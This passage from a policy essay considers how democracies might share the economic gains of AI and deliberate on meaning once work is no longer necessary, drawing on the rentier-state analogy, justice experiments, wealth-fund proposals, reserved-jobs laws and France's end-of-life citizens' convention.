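All these explanations assume that governments still have to care what ordinary people want. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that they might not. They compare AI to oil. Some states live mainly on oil revenue instead of on taxes from their citizens, and political scientists call them rentier states. Drago and Laine reason roughly as follows:

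1. Governments and companies invest in people's education, health and incomes largely because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers.
2. AI that can replace human labour would let them earn most of their revenue without people.
3. Powerful organisations mostly do what they have an incentive to do.
4. So they would stop investing in people, who would by then have lost the means to make them.

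Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that states had a reason to build schools and extend political rights because they needed educated workers and a motivated army. If so, universal suffrage may depend on conditions that AI would remove.

The comparison with oil is weaker than it looks. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), which repeats the argument, says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are high-income countries whose governments spend heavily on their citizens. Saudis do lack control over the government that pays them. Norway had been a democracy for decades when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. Political scientists still dispute whether oil makes countries less democratic. On the forum LessWrong, one co-author told a sceptic that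 *The Intelligence Curse* describes a "class of concerns" that could apply in many futures, not a single scenario.

Pensioners are a better counterexample. Most of them produce little that the state needs, yet democracies spend more on them than on almost any other group, because they vote. The displaced clerk could vote too. This reply works as long as officials, police and soldiers obey whoever wins the election. A government that ignored the result would need these people's help, which they could refuse. If a few people commanded AI systems that did all those jobs, losing an election would matter less to them. The premise about incentives is therefore the weakest, but only while governments need people to carry out their orders.

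Antoine Vergne, who promotes citizens' assemblies, accepts the diagnosis but does not share the faith in elections. In *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* he argues that legislatures are too slow and too open to lobbying, and that standing assemblies chosen by lot would be harder to capture. Assemblies might well be harder to capture, but if the owners of AI no longer needed anybody's cooperation, they could ignore an assembly as easily as a parliament.

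A more useful response is to act while people still have leverage, so *Token Taxes* proposes that governments tax the use of AI models early. Companies often charge for this use by the token, the unit of text that a model processes. Growiec and colleagues doubt that this tax base would last. In their model, AI software eventually becomes so abundant that its share of income shrinks towards zero, and almost all income goes to the owners of physical capital such as chips and robots. A token tax could reduce inequality for some years and then raise almost nothing.

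### Choosing a rule before knowing one's place

People might agree on a rule more easily if they did not know how it would affect them. John Rawls imagined people choosing principles of justice behind a "veil of ignorance", and thought they would care most about the worst-off. Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer tested this idea in laboratory experiments and reported the results in *Choosing Justice* (1992).

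The experimenters put students in groups of five and explained four rules for judging how a society shares its income. Each group discussed the rules and could adopt one only unanimously. The experimenters then gave each person a random place in an income distribution that fitted the group's rule, and paid them accordingly. Groups that failed to agree would have got a distribution picked at random.

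To compare the rules, suppose there are three societies, each with three equally large classes. The classes earn $10,000, $30,000 and $80,000 in society A; $16,000, $30,000 and $65,000 in B; and $20,000, $26,000 and $38,000 in C. Average income is $40,000 in A, $37,000 in B and $28,000 in C. The last column shows what the experimenters' 81 groups chose.

| Rule | Society it selects | Groups choosing it, per cent |
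|---|---|---|
| Highest average | A | 12 |
| Highest average, with nobody below a floor (say 15) | B | 78 |
| Highest average, with a limit on the gap between top and bottom (say 40) | C | 9 |
| Highest income for the poorest | C | 1 |

One of the 81 groups chose Rawls's rule. Most wanted to protect people from poverty and otherwise let total income grow. The groups also had to decide how high the floor should be, which matters as much as the choice of rule. In the example, a floor of 10 would select society A and a floor of 18 would select society C. So a country could agree almost unanimously on an income floor for everyone without having settled how to share the gains from AI.

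In further sessions, participants earned money by correcting spelling mistakes, and the rule transferred money from high earners to low earners. People who received transfers tended to work harder if their group had chosen the rule than if the experimenters had imposed it. This is some evidence, from a small and artificial task, that helping to choose a rule changes how people respond to it.

Later studies mostly also found support for a guaranteed minimum. Polish students in a study by Grzegorz Lissowski, Tadeusz Tyszka and Włodzimierz Okrasa (1991) preferred the highest average with a minimum. Philip Michelbach and colleagues (2003), who asked Americans to judge distributions individually, found that people weighed several principles against each other and that a substantial minority did put the worst-off first. The study that comes closest to testing this with AI is by Laura Weidinger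 and colleagues (2023), who asked about 2,500 participants to choose how an AI assistant should help members of a group collecting resources. Participants who did not know whether they would start in a good or bad position were more likely than those who knew to choose an assistant that helped the worst-placed member.

Transformative AI puts voters under some of the uncertainty of a veil of ignorance, though not all of it, since a shareholder still knows that he owns shares. A radiologist, a lawyer and a programmer can't be sure which of them will still earn a good wage in ten years, so all three have a selfish reason to want a generous income floor. Once the winners know who they are, they lose that reason. This is an argument for settling at least the general rule early, while the figures are still uncertain.

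### What voters and parliaments have chosen

On 5 June 2016, 77 per cent of Swiss voters rejected an unconditional basic income. The proposed constitutional article left the amount and the funding to parliament. Campaigners suggested 2,500 francs a month for each adult, and the government warned of large tax rises. Voters therefore had to decide without knowing the cost, and many probably assumed it would be high. American local officials have also opposed the idea, but the Swiss vote took place before chatbots could do office work.

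Alaskans have accepted something similar on a smaller scale. In 1976 they voted to put part of the state's oil income into a permanent fund, and since 1982 the state has paid nearly every resident an equal yearly dividend. When politicians asked in 1999 whether they could spend some of the fund's earnings on government, 83 per cent of voters said no. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend had not reduced employment overall, although it had increased part-time work. The payments are rarely more than about $2,000, so Alaska's experience is weak evidence about the effects of an income people could live on.

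The dividend competes with schools for state money, and it is less secure than its popularity suggests. In 2016 the governor, Bill Walker, cut it by about half to help close a budget deficit. The state's supreme court upheld the cut, and legislators have argued over the amount ever since.

Norway's parliament avoided this contest by paying no cheques. It created an oil fund in 1990 and later adopted a guideline that limits yearly spending from the fund to its expected return, now about 3 per cent. The money goes into the ordinary budget and supports public services. Hill and Menke, in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, put the fund at $2.2 trillion, or nearly $400,000 per Norwegian. Any majority could have dropped the guideline, but the parties held to it because they broadly agreed on it.

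Before Mongolia's 2008 election, the two main parties competed to promise citizens money from the country's mines. One offered every citizen a million tugriks, and the other offered one and a half million. The payments that followed outpaced mining revenue, and the government ended them in 2012. In 2017 parliament passed a law requiring a deliberative poll before it changed the constitution, and that April 669 randomly selected Mongolians met in the capital. Their support for some popular ideas, including a second chamber of parliament, fell steeply. Parliament's 2019 amendments include a clause that directs mineral wealth into a national fund and calls for its fair distribution. Most of the poll's agenda concerned the powers of the president, parliament and civil service, so the poll gives this clause only indirect support. The 2017 law does show that a country can make deliberation a legal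 condition of changing its constitution.

### Proposals for sharing the gains from AI

Most of the big American proposals of 2025 and 2026 would give the public a share in AI companies or raise taxes on them. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the most radical on 18 June 2026. It would create a $7 trillion sovereign wealth fund through a one-off tax that companies would pay in stock (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). Sam Altman's idea, reportedly that all AI companies give the US government a stake, is a tenth as large (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, citing the Financial Times). OpenAI had already published a list of ideas in April, including robot taxes and a public wealth fund (The Next Web, 2026, *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund*).

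| Backer | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Sen. Bernie Sanders | The public receives half the stock of the largest AI companies, and a yearly dividend of more than $1,000 each |
| Sam Altman | Leading AI companies each give 5 per cent of their stock, about $800 billion in all |
| OpenAI | A national fund invests in AI and other firms and pays citizens the returns; taxes shift from payrolls to capital |
| Sen. Mark Kelly | Technology firms pay into an "AI Horizon Fund" for workers, infrastructure and the environment |
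| Sen. Elizabeth Warren | A tax on AI, with attention to the energy that data centres use |
| Rep. Sam Liccardo | Tax credits for employers who help train workers |
| One Project, a non-profit | Industries that gain from AI pay a dividend, which citizens allocate through participatory budgeting |

A 5 per cent annual dividend from Altman's fund would give each American a little under $120 a year. Hill and Menke, who favour a permanent fund, object that Altman's would also run out. In *Congress Shouldn't Stop AI Innovation* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), Liccardo does not propose sharing ownership, because he expects AI to create millions of jobs and wants people to be able to fill them.

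Public ownership is already happening without much debate. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* cites a count by the Cato Institute, whose analyst Tad DeHaven says Congress did not approve the purchases. The companies include the chipmaker Intel. DeHaven compares the government to a referee with a stake in the teams. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, adds that a government with a stake in companies would have a reason never to let them fail.

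These objections are strong where safety is concerned. If every voter's dividend rose with the profits of AI companies, a legislator who proposed delaying a dangerous model would also be proposing to cut voters' dividends. Sanders answers that the public's shares would carry votes, which a commission could use to block harmful decisions. The president would nominate its seven members from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. A president who wanted faster development could nominate the people on that list most sympathetic to that aim. One Project's *How to Make AI Serve the Public* proposes that participatory institutions, rather than any administration, control the shares. *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker 2026) also defends public stakes, on the ground that they bring civic benefits as well as money.

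Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may want a public shareholder as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their difficulty in making a profit. Sanders says the companies, not the government, would bear the loss if their value fell. The government would lose no investment, because it would have paid nothing for its shares, but families that had come to rely on the dividend would bear a loss too.

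Growiec and colleagues still give a reason to prefer shares to cash. A basic income of $12,000 a year stays at $12,000 until legislators raise it, and owners of capital would lobby against a rise. The income from an equal, untransferable share of the country's capital rises automatically as capital earns more. If the public held a tenth of all capital, and capital's share of national income rose from 40 to 90 per cent, the public's income from it would rise from 4 to 9 per cent of national income without a vote. Their reasoning also implies that a fund that invests only in AI model developers could miss most of the gains, if these go to the owners of chips, robots and power plants. Norway's fund, by contrast, invests in thousands of companies around the world.

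A legislature would also have to choose between paying out the revenue from a tax on AI now and saving it. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), paying it out gave the lowest inequality in the short run but left the public owning nothing, while saving it built up a public stake but did less for people's incomes at first. The paper leaves that choice to politics. A 60-year-old clerk who has just lost her job and a 20-year-old student might reasonably choose differently.

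Apparently no deliberative body has compared these proposals. The Swiss assembly on AI asked for a levy but did not consider ownership, and the American deliberative polls on AI dealt with products. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) invited people to choose among its ideas "through the democratic process" and reported more than 400 responses by June. The company will decide what to do with the answers to this consultation.

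*69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a survey in which that share supported making AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund. An assembly would have to weigh the dividend against schools and against the freedom to slow the companies down, which the survey's respondents would not have had to do. Participatory budgeting has not yet been used for sums this large. According to One Project, the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre allocated up to $160 million in a year this way. Sanders's dividend would be more than 2,000 times that amount.

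### Sharing between countries

Sanders argues that the public deserves half of the AI companies because AI draws on "the collective knowledge of humanity". But his bill would pay nothing to people outside the United States, who make up most of humanity. If everyone in the world shared the same total, each person would receive about $43 a year, compared with the $1,000 that each American would get under the bill.

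No American legislature has a mandate to make that exchange, and few of its voters would support it. Other countries have much less to divide. Growiec and colleagues note that where foreigners own the capital and the AI, the income goes abroad, and a domestic tax can reach only what is left. *The Invisibility Hypothesis* (2026) describes a worse possibility for poor countries. Colonial powers needed their labour and raw materials, but an economy run by AI might need neither, which would leave these countries with little to bargain with.

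Governments are trying several ways round this. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, told ministries in November 2026 to study a fund like the one Sanders proposes, according to the Malaysian site Lowyat.NET, but he has not said who would pay for it. Malaysia already attaches conditions to investment. Google, which is investing $15 billion there, has agreed to spend 600 million ringgit on water supplies and to train 1,000 Malaysians in AI. Canada has its own AI developer, Cohere, in which the government has agreed to invest up to C$1.6 billion. Bloomberg's *Canada’s Sovereign Wealth Fund to Start Its Retail Offering in 2027* (2026) describes a separate fund with C$25 billion of public money that can buy shares in Canadian AI companies.

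A country without such a company could tax what foreign developers sell to its people. Canada tried a similar tax on digital services but dropped it in June 2025, two days after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. A treaty would protect small countries better, but the largest attempt has already lost much of its force. More than 130 governments agreed in 2021 on a minimum tax of 15 per cent on the profits of large companies, and in January 2026 they agreed to exempt American multinationals, which own most of the frontier models, from its main provisions.

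One Project proposes a Global AI Assembly, modelled partly on the International Atomic Energy Agency, in which randomly chosen citizens would set principles for sharing AI's wealth. One Project suggests that democratic states could start without China, because a few of them control the supply of advanced chips. But those few states also hold most of the wealth that the assembly would ask them to share. The assembly could work out a fair division and embarrass governments that refused it, but members from countries such as Kenya and Malaysia could not make Americans give up their wealth by outvoting them.

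## Whether a democracy can deliberate about meaning

Even if the income from AI were divided fairly, people would still have to work out what to do with their days. Many liberals think each person should answer that question for themselves, and that a parliament or citizens' assembly should not discuss it.

### What meaning is

The philosopher Susan Wolf argues in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2010) that a meaningful activity must be worthwhile to the person doing it and also have some value apart from that person's enthusiasm. Under the second condition, a life happily spent counting paper clips would not be meaningful. This condition also makes the subject politically sensitive, because a government could claim to know better than a citizen whether her life has meaning.

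Meaning differs from happiness, income and status. Roy Baumeister and colleagues (2013) surveyed nearly 400 American adults and found that those who gave more to others tended to find their lives more meaningful. So did those with more worry and stress, though they tended to be less happy. Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener (2014) compared surveys from 132 countries and found that people in rich countries were more satisfied with their lives, but people in poor countries were more likely to say that their lives had an important purpose. They attributed this largely to religion. Status depends on rank, so one person's gain is usually another's loss, but a hospital cleaner may find her work more worthwhile than a famous barrister finds his.

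### What work gives people

The classic study of life without work took place in Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory closed around 1930. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel led a team that observed the villagers in the winter of 1931 to 1932. People had far more time to read but borrowed about half as many library books as before. Unemployed men walked slowly, stopped often, and could remember little of what they had done in a day. Women, who still had households to run, kept more of a timetable. Jahoda later concluded that, besides a wage, a job gives people a structure for their time, contacts outside the family, shared purposes, status and regular activity.

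The villagers had also become very poor, so Marienthal cannot show how much of the damage came from losing work rather than money. Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues (2022) separated the two in an experiment with 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, giving some of them paid work and others about the same amount in cash. Work improved people's psychological wellbeing and cash alone did not, and two-thirds of the workers were willing to go on for a while without pay. However, the refugees had few other things to do, fewer than a displaced clerk in Lyon would have.

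Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb (2014) found that long-term unemployed people in Germany became more satisfied with life when they reached retirement, although their incomes and daily routines hardly changed. Part of the harm of unemployment therefore seems to come from the expectation that people should have a job, and societies can change that expectation.

For *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Google DeepMind, where Jacobs works, supported the research. Jacobs sorted workers by what they mainly valued in their jobs and asked how they would spend their time if they lost the job but kept an income.

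| Mainly valued | Per cent of workers | Most common plan |
|---|---|---|
| The work itself | 33 | Volunteering or caring for others (57 per cent) |
| Pay and benefits | 26 | Leisure or travel (79 per cent) |
| The company of others | 23 | Volunteering or caring for others (51 per cent) |
| Recognition and prestige | 17 | Formal work, such as starting a business (55 per cent) |

Three of the four categories have nothing to do with money, so people answering at random might also fall into them about three times in four. The incomes people said they would accept to quit are more informative. Most would leave their jobs for a guaranteed income equal to their salary, but a fifth would stay even if offered 120 per cent of it. That share was about the same among low and high earners. The typical worker who valued the work itself would quit for 80 per cent of salary, compared with 70 per cent for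 the typical worker who valued pay. The gap shrank to a few percentage points after Jacobs adjusted for income, occupation and other differences. The offer was hypothetical, and people may misjudge how they would feel after a year at home. Still, the answers suggest that a basic income would satisfy most people but leave a large minority feeling that they had lost something it could not replace.

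Many workers would like AI to take over part of their jobs. In *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), the most common reason American workers gave for wanting to automate a task was that it would free them for high-value work, which appeared in 69 per cent of responses. They would gain this benefit only if AI leaves some high-value work for them to do.

### Life without necessary work

In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), the philosopher John Danaher would welcome a world in which nobody had to work, because he thinks paid work is bad for most people and getting worse. He worries more about automation outside the workplace, which could turn people into passive recipients of whatever machines discover and decide. He proposes that people pursue games, crafts and other projects for their own sake, partly in virtual worlds.

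Daniel Susskind, an economist, is less willing to leave people to find their own purposes. *A World Without Work* (2020) proposes a basic income for those who contribute to their community in some way, and "leisure policies" to help people use their free time well. Somebody would then have to decide whether writing poetry counts as a contribution or whether only work such as looking after a neighbour does.

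Nick Bostrom, in *Deep Utopia* (2024), imagines machines that do everything better than people, including raising children. He thinks people could still enjoy themselves and set goals that count only if they reach them unaided, as mountaineers do when they refuse a helicopter. They could also keep traditions and friendships in which it matters that a particular person takes part.

Danaher's society could largely pay people and leave them alone, whereas Susskind's could not function without public decisions about which activities are worthwhile.

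### The argument for neutrality

State neutrality is the principle that a state should not favour one view of the good life over another. It supports an argument against deliberating on meaning:

1. Citizens reasonably disagree about what makes a life good.
2. The state may coerce people only on grounds that all of them could accept.
3. So meaning is no business of public deliberation.

Rawls accepted the second premise only for the constitution and questions of basic justice. He named national parks, wilderness and public money for the arts as matters that voters may usually settle on other grounds. He also argued on neutral grounds that society should act as employer of last resort, because people without the chance of meaningful work lose their self-respect and their sense of belonging to society.

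Ronald Dworkin's version is broader. In the essay "Liberalism" (1978) he argued that a government fails to treat its citizens as equals if its decisions depend on a view of what gives value to life, since it then ranks some citizens' views above others'. He also thought that pushing people into activities they do not value does not make their lives better. Yet he defended subsidies for the arts, arguing that they leave later generations a richer stock of possibilities.

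The conclusion goes further than the premises, because they restrict coercion and deliberation is only discussion. Deliberation may also be the best way to find out which grounds everyone could accept. Critics of neutrality add that citizens also disagree reasonably about justice. If reasonable disagreement were enough to take a subject off the agenda, parliaments could not discuss how to tax AI companies either.

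Joseph Raz rejected the idea that the state should be neutral about how people live. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) he argued that people are autonomous only if they have a range of worthwhile options, and that these depend on shared practices which no individual can sustain alone. Nobody can be an orchestral musician, for example, in a country without orchestras. The state should therefore support worthwhile ways of living, mainly by means other than force. On this view, a government that sent every displaced worker a cheque but let libraries, sports clubs and theatres close would leave them with few good uses for their time. The danger is that officials would decide which activities are worthwhile, and may well favour orchestras over video games.

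Policies also affect how people find meaning when nobody discusses them in those terms. Suppose AI raises output per hour by two-thirds. A country could cut the working week from five days to three and produce as much as before, or keep the five days and produce two-thirds more. Rawls accepted that no state can be neutral in its effects and asked only that its aims be neutral, but neutral aims such as health, safety and growth may not settle this choice. Doing nothing favours people who want more goods, because a single employee can rarely negotiate a three-day week. Schools face the same difficulty when they choose between teaching job skills and music. Lawmakers face it when they regulate AI companions, chatbots designed to act as friends or partners, because a teenager who spends her evenings with one learns from it what to expect of friends.

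### Reserving jobs for humans

In August 2026, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates proposed that society leave some jobs or tasks to people even when AI or robots could do them (Axios, *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI*, 2026). He called this domain "Human Reserved" (The National, 2026) and compared it to nature reserves, which people could have developed but did not because the loss would be too great (Tom's Hardware, *Bill Gates calls for some jobs to be 'Human Reserved'*).

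Legislators have begun to consider such rules. New Jersey's Assembly Bill 5529, introduced in September, would require every public school employee, from teachers to bus drivers and cafeteria workers, to be a "natural person". Its sponsors want human beings, not AI, to deal with students, according to Shore News Network's *New Jersey Lawmakers Move to Stop AI From Replacing Teachers*. Rhode Island has passed a law that lets AI support mental health care but not replace therapists, the Social Science Research Council notes.

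*Why (not) use AI?* (2025) asked people about AI replacing teachers, lawyers, telemarketers and other workers, and distinguished reasoning that weighs costs and benefits from reasoning that applies rules. A parent who says that children learn less from a machine is weighing costs and benefits. Everyone could accept that reason for a law, but it would no longer hold if AI tutors came to teach better than people. A parent who says that a person ought to teach a child, whatever the test scores, is applying a rule that rests on a view of a good childhood others may reject. The sponsors' statement is closer to the second parent's view.

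Gates also gives a reason to limit the use of robots, and a neutral state could accept it. His example is a 55-year-old who has always worked in construction and cannot retrain for health care. Fairness to that worker supports introducing robots slowly, over years or decades, but not keeping them out permanently, because people now at school will not have spent forty years on building sites when the robots arrive.

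It also matters whom the rule restricts. A public school system has to choose some form of teaching, and a parent who prefers an AI tutor can still use one at home. A permanent ban on robots in house-building would make a young family pay more for a home to preserve a way of working that it may not care about. Dworkin's objection therefore seems strong against the robot ban and fairly weak against the schools bill. Someone quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Statehouse AI Job-Loss Solutions Range From Punitive to Positive* objects to both on economic grounds, arguing that the car put New York's carriage drivers out of work but created jobs for taxi drivers. The objection depends on people remaining better than machines at some of the new jobs.

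Reserved jobs might also fail to provide meaning. The philosopher Jon Elster argued in 1988 that a job created to give people self-respect tends not to give it, because the worker knows why the job exists. That seems right about a builder who lays bricks beside an idle robot, but less convincing about a nurse, if patients want a person at the bedside as well as competent care. Even in nursing, a rule that reserves the job for people may preserve little more than the job title. The Social Science Research Council reports researchers' doubts about laws that keep a "human in the loop", which one researcher calls "procedural theater". The New Jersey bill does not stop teachers from using AI, so a school could comply by paying one adult to watch thirty children at screens. To prevent that, legislators would have to say what they want a teacher to be for a child, which is a question about the good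 life.

### Ethics commissions

Governments have referred questions like these to expert commissions. After the first birth by in vitro fertilisation in 1978, Britain set up a committee of 16 under the philosopher Mary Warnock to consider what the law should allow. Its members could not agree on the moral status of an embryo, but their 1984 report recommended allowing scientists to study embryos under licence for up to 14 days after fertilisation, roughly the point after which an embryo can no longer split into twins. Three members opposed all such research, and another four opposed creating embryos for it. The report printed their dissents under their names.

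The report did not persuade MPs at once. In 1985 they voted by 238 to 66 for a bill that would have banned embryo research, though it later ran out of time. Parliament then adopted the 14-day limit in 1990, along with a licensing authority. The limit settled how long researchers could keep an embryo and left people free to disagree about what an embryo is. A rule on human jobs could do the same if a mother who thinks teaching is sacred and one who simply distrusts AI can both vote for it.

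The US President's Council on Bioethics dealt with meaning more directly. Its report *Beyond Therapy* (2003) asked what would become of achievement, ageing and happiness if drugs and genetic techniques could improve healthy people, and whether an athlete's or a student's success would still be their own. The report offered reflections and hardly any policy, so legislators had little to vote on. Many scientists thought President Bush had chosen members who shared his views. The dispute grew in 2004 when the White House dropped the biologist Elizabeth Blackburn, who then accused the council of presenting the science selectively. President Obama closed the council in 2009 because he wanted practical options. Few people outside it had reason to treat its reflections as their own.

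Parliament and the government each nominate half the members of the German Ethics Council, which published *Mensch und Maschine* ("Human and Machine") in March 2023. The council asked whether each use of AI in medicine, schools, public communication and administration widened or narrowed people's ability to direct their own lives. It rejected replacing teachers entirely, even to relieve a shortage, as contrary to its understanding of education. Members disagreed about software that monitors pupils' attention and emotions, and the report recorded the split. The council can only advise, so a parent who sees school only as a supplier of skills can reject its understanding of education without breaking any law.

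### The French convention on the end of life

In 2022 President Macron called for a citizens' convention on whether French law on dying needed to change. The CESE, a state advisory council of unions, employers and associations, organised it. From December 2022 to April 2023, 184 people chosen by lot met for 27 days over nine sessions and questioned some 60 experts and public figures. None dropped out. According to the CESE, they voted one day in February on how to improve existing care and the next day, with 167 present, on assisted dying.

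Almost everyone (97 per cent) wanted better care for the dying, and 65 proposals for it received more than 66 per cent of the vote. Assisted dying had 76 per cent in favour and 23 per cent against. The report gives the supporters' seven main arguments, including freedom of choice and the limits of sedation, and the opponents' five. Some opponents made arguments about meaning, saying that adding up individual wishes does not make a society and that a legal right to die would oblige every patient and family to consider it. A new option can change life even for people who do not want it, and an AI teacher that is cheaper than the human one may do the same.

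Members also formed eight groups, ranging from those who wanted only to apply the existing law to those who wanted access for anyone of sound mind, and each group wrote its own position. One member, Jean-Noël Jourdan, told a committee of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, that 184 citizens could not agree on a single position. According to CESE's *Fin de vie* (2026), 92 per cent nevertheless voted to adopt the report. If the same people took part in both votes, well over half of the opponents endorsed a document whose main conclusion they rejected, presumably because it stated their case fairly. The French report was better in this respect than the Swiss assembly's report on AI, which gave few of the arguments behind its proposals.

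Parliament took three more years to pass an assisted dying law. A government bill lapsed when Macron dissolved the Assembly in 2024, and the deputy Olivier Falorni introduced another in March 2025. The Assembly passed it at second reading in February 2026 by 229 votes to 226, while nobody opposed a separate bill on palliative care, as Linternaute's *Loi sur la fin de vie* reports. After the Senate had rejected the assisted dying bill three times, the Assembly adopted it on 15 July by 291 to 241, with 29 abstentions (Xinhua's *L'Assemblée nationale française adopte définitivement une proposition de loi* (2026)).

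The law is stricter than the version most popular in the convention. Forty per cent of members wanted patients to choose between taking a lethal substance themselves and having someone else administer it, while 28 per cent wanted to allow administration by someone else only as an exception. The deputies chose the second option. According to Vidal's *La proposition de loi sur l'aide à mourir définitivement adoptée* (2026), a doctor or nurse may administer the substance only if the patient is physically unable to take it. The patient must be an adult with a serious, incurable and life-threatening illness, and psychological suffering alone never qualifies.

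The Constitutional Council upheld the law on 14 August but attached conditions. A whole institution, such as a Catholic nursing home, may refuse to take part if patients have an alternative nearby, and a pharmacist may refuse to prepare the substance (La Gazette France's *Aide à mourir*). The law appeared in the official journal on 19 August, according to RTL's *L'aide à mourir entre officiellement dans le droit français* (2026). It should apply from early 2027, once the government has issued the necessary decrees (24matins' *Aide à mourir* (2026)).

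The French convention did not produce a national consensus. Deputies who voted for or against split 55 to 45 percent, much closer than the convention's members. But the convention did separate what nearly everyone accepted from what they did not, and parliament divided its two bills the same way. Members of a similar convention on AI and work might agree almost unanimously on retraining but remain split over reserved jobs. They would need a question as definite as the French one, which asked whether the law was adequate. Landemore wants to ask the world "What is AI for?", which would give members much less to vote on.

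In Landemore's plan, AI models would gather and summarise people's answers. She cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 leading models with surveys from 88 countries. Some models were more secular or more individualist than any of the societies, and they tended to compress moral differences. She suggests reporting results by region instead of as one global average. But people within a region also disagree, and a summary by such a model could easily leave out the views of the French opponents.

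### Religious contributions

Religious leaders have much to say about meaning, and several spoke about AI in 2025 and 2026. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (January 2025) argued that human intelligence involves the body, relationships and a search for truth, and that AI should not be treated as its equal. In May 2025 the evangelical pastors Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez urged President Trump to develop AI cautiously and to take advice from religious leaders. Pope Leo XIV signed his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, in May 2026, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum*, which dealt with industrial workers. The new encyclical compares the AI race to the Tower of Babel, a human achievement that concentrates power, weakens truth and turns people into data points, according to Axios' *5 ways Pope Leo says AI could warp humanity* (2026).

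An atheist can reject the Bible story and still accept the warning about concentrated power. Like Rawls, Jürgen Habermas would let religious citizens argue in their own terms, provided that somebody translates their claims into reasons open to everyone before a law passes. He wanted non-believers to share that work, since religious traditions may preserve insights that secular ones have lost. Some claims can't be translated this way. If a Catholic school refuses AI teachers because God made humans for one another, legislators could allow the refusal without sharing the belief, provided parents had another school nearby, much as the Constitutional Council did for nursing homes.

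### Self-government as a source of meaning

Some political thinkers hold that taking part in self-government gives life meaning. Hannah Arendt, in *On Revolution* (1963), wrote that the American revolutionaries discovered a "public happiness" in debating and deciding together, which private comfort could not give them. Politics could also supply much of what Jahoda found that jobs provide, including regular activity, contacts outside the family and a shared purpose. If AI freed people from work, they would have more time for politics.

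The evidence that direct democracy makes people more satisfied with their lives is mixed. Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer (2000) found that people in Swiss cantons with stronger referendum rights were more satisfied. Foreigners, who could not vote, benefited less, which suggests that participation itself had some value. A later study by David Dorn and colleagues (2008) found no robust effect after allowing for cultural differences between the cantons.

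Many people may not want to deliberate. John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse, in *Stealth Democracy* (2002), concluded that most Americans would rather leave politics to others, as long as those in charge did not serve themselves. Michael Neblo and colleagues (2010) replied that many people avoid politics because they dislike the kind on offer, and that young and less educated people were especially willing to deliberate. But saying yes in a survey takes little effort, and few of the people the Swiss organisers invited were willing to spend four days deliberating about AI. The 184 French members stayed for all 27 days, but they had already agreed to take part.

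Conventions also have little room for people who do want to take part. If France held 100 conventions of 184 people every year, about one adult in fifty would serve on one over sixty years of adult life. Parties, unions, parish councils and school boards could occupy many more people, and for longer.

Rawls would have objected to a government that promoted political life as the best life, since that favours one view of the good over others. He accepted that a democracy may encourage its citizens to take part in politics if protecting their freedom requires it. A state could give people paid time off to sit on an assembly for that reason, but it would have no reason to look down on someone who spent the same week fishing.

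## Whether public deliberation can keep pace with AI

The French convention on the end of life took about seven months, from President Macron's announcement to its last session, and parliament took three more years to pass a law. The medical facts about dying hardly changed in that time, but the facts about AI would have changed much more. The table shows how much the length of software tasks AI can complete would grow during four real processes, at the UN panel's rate of one doubling every four to seven months.

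| Process | Example | Time | Growth in task length meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online consultation | Anthropic's AI interviews with Claude users, 2025 | 1 week of interviews | Almost none |
| Deliberative poll | Mongolia's, on its constitution, 2017 | Under 4 months from the law requiring it | At most 1.5 to 2 times |
| National assembly | The French convention, 2022 to 2023 | About 7 months | 2 to 3.4 times |
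| Law | The EU's AI Act, from proposal to entry into force | About 40 months | 50 to 1,000 times |

These multiples are rough because the trend covers only software tasks and may not last. It may also understate how fast AI is improving. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) reports that the evaluator METR found Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was doing more of the work.

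Most of the delay comes from legislating, which AI can shorten less easily than consultation. In *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress*, Noveck reports a British government estimate that 25 analysts needed three months to process a consultation with 30,000 responses, or roughly 20 minutes per response. AI tools can now sort thousands in minutes. But faster reading would not have helped Madrid's online platform, where residents submitted more than 28,000 proposals in seven years and the city enacted one. A proposal needed the support of 1 per cent of the population and then waited more than a year for a final decision.

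### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people could easily change its course but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive. He gives the example of a British royal commission in the early 1900s, which thought the worst effect of cars would be the dust they threw up from untarred roads. Once people had rebuilt their towns around cars, they understood the real problems and could do much less about them.

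Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* applies the dilemma to his own industry. In 2023 and 2024 Anthropic expected that AI might one day help build biological weapons or escape control, but it did not know what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. It therefore supported laws requiring companies to disclose their safety procedures, and wanted to wait for better evidence before supporting binding rules. By 2026 Amodei thought that evidence was available, and he now wants compulsory testing for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.

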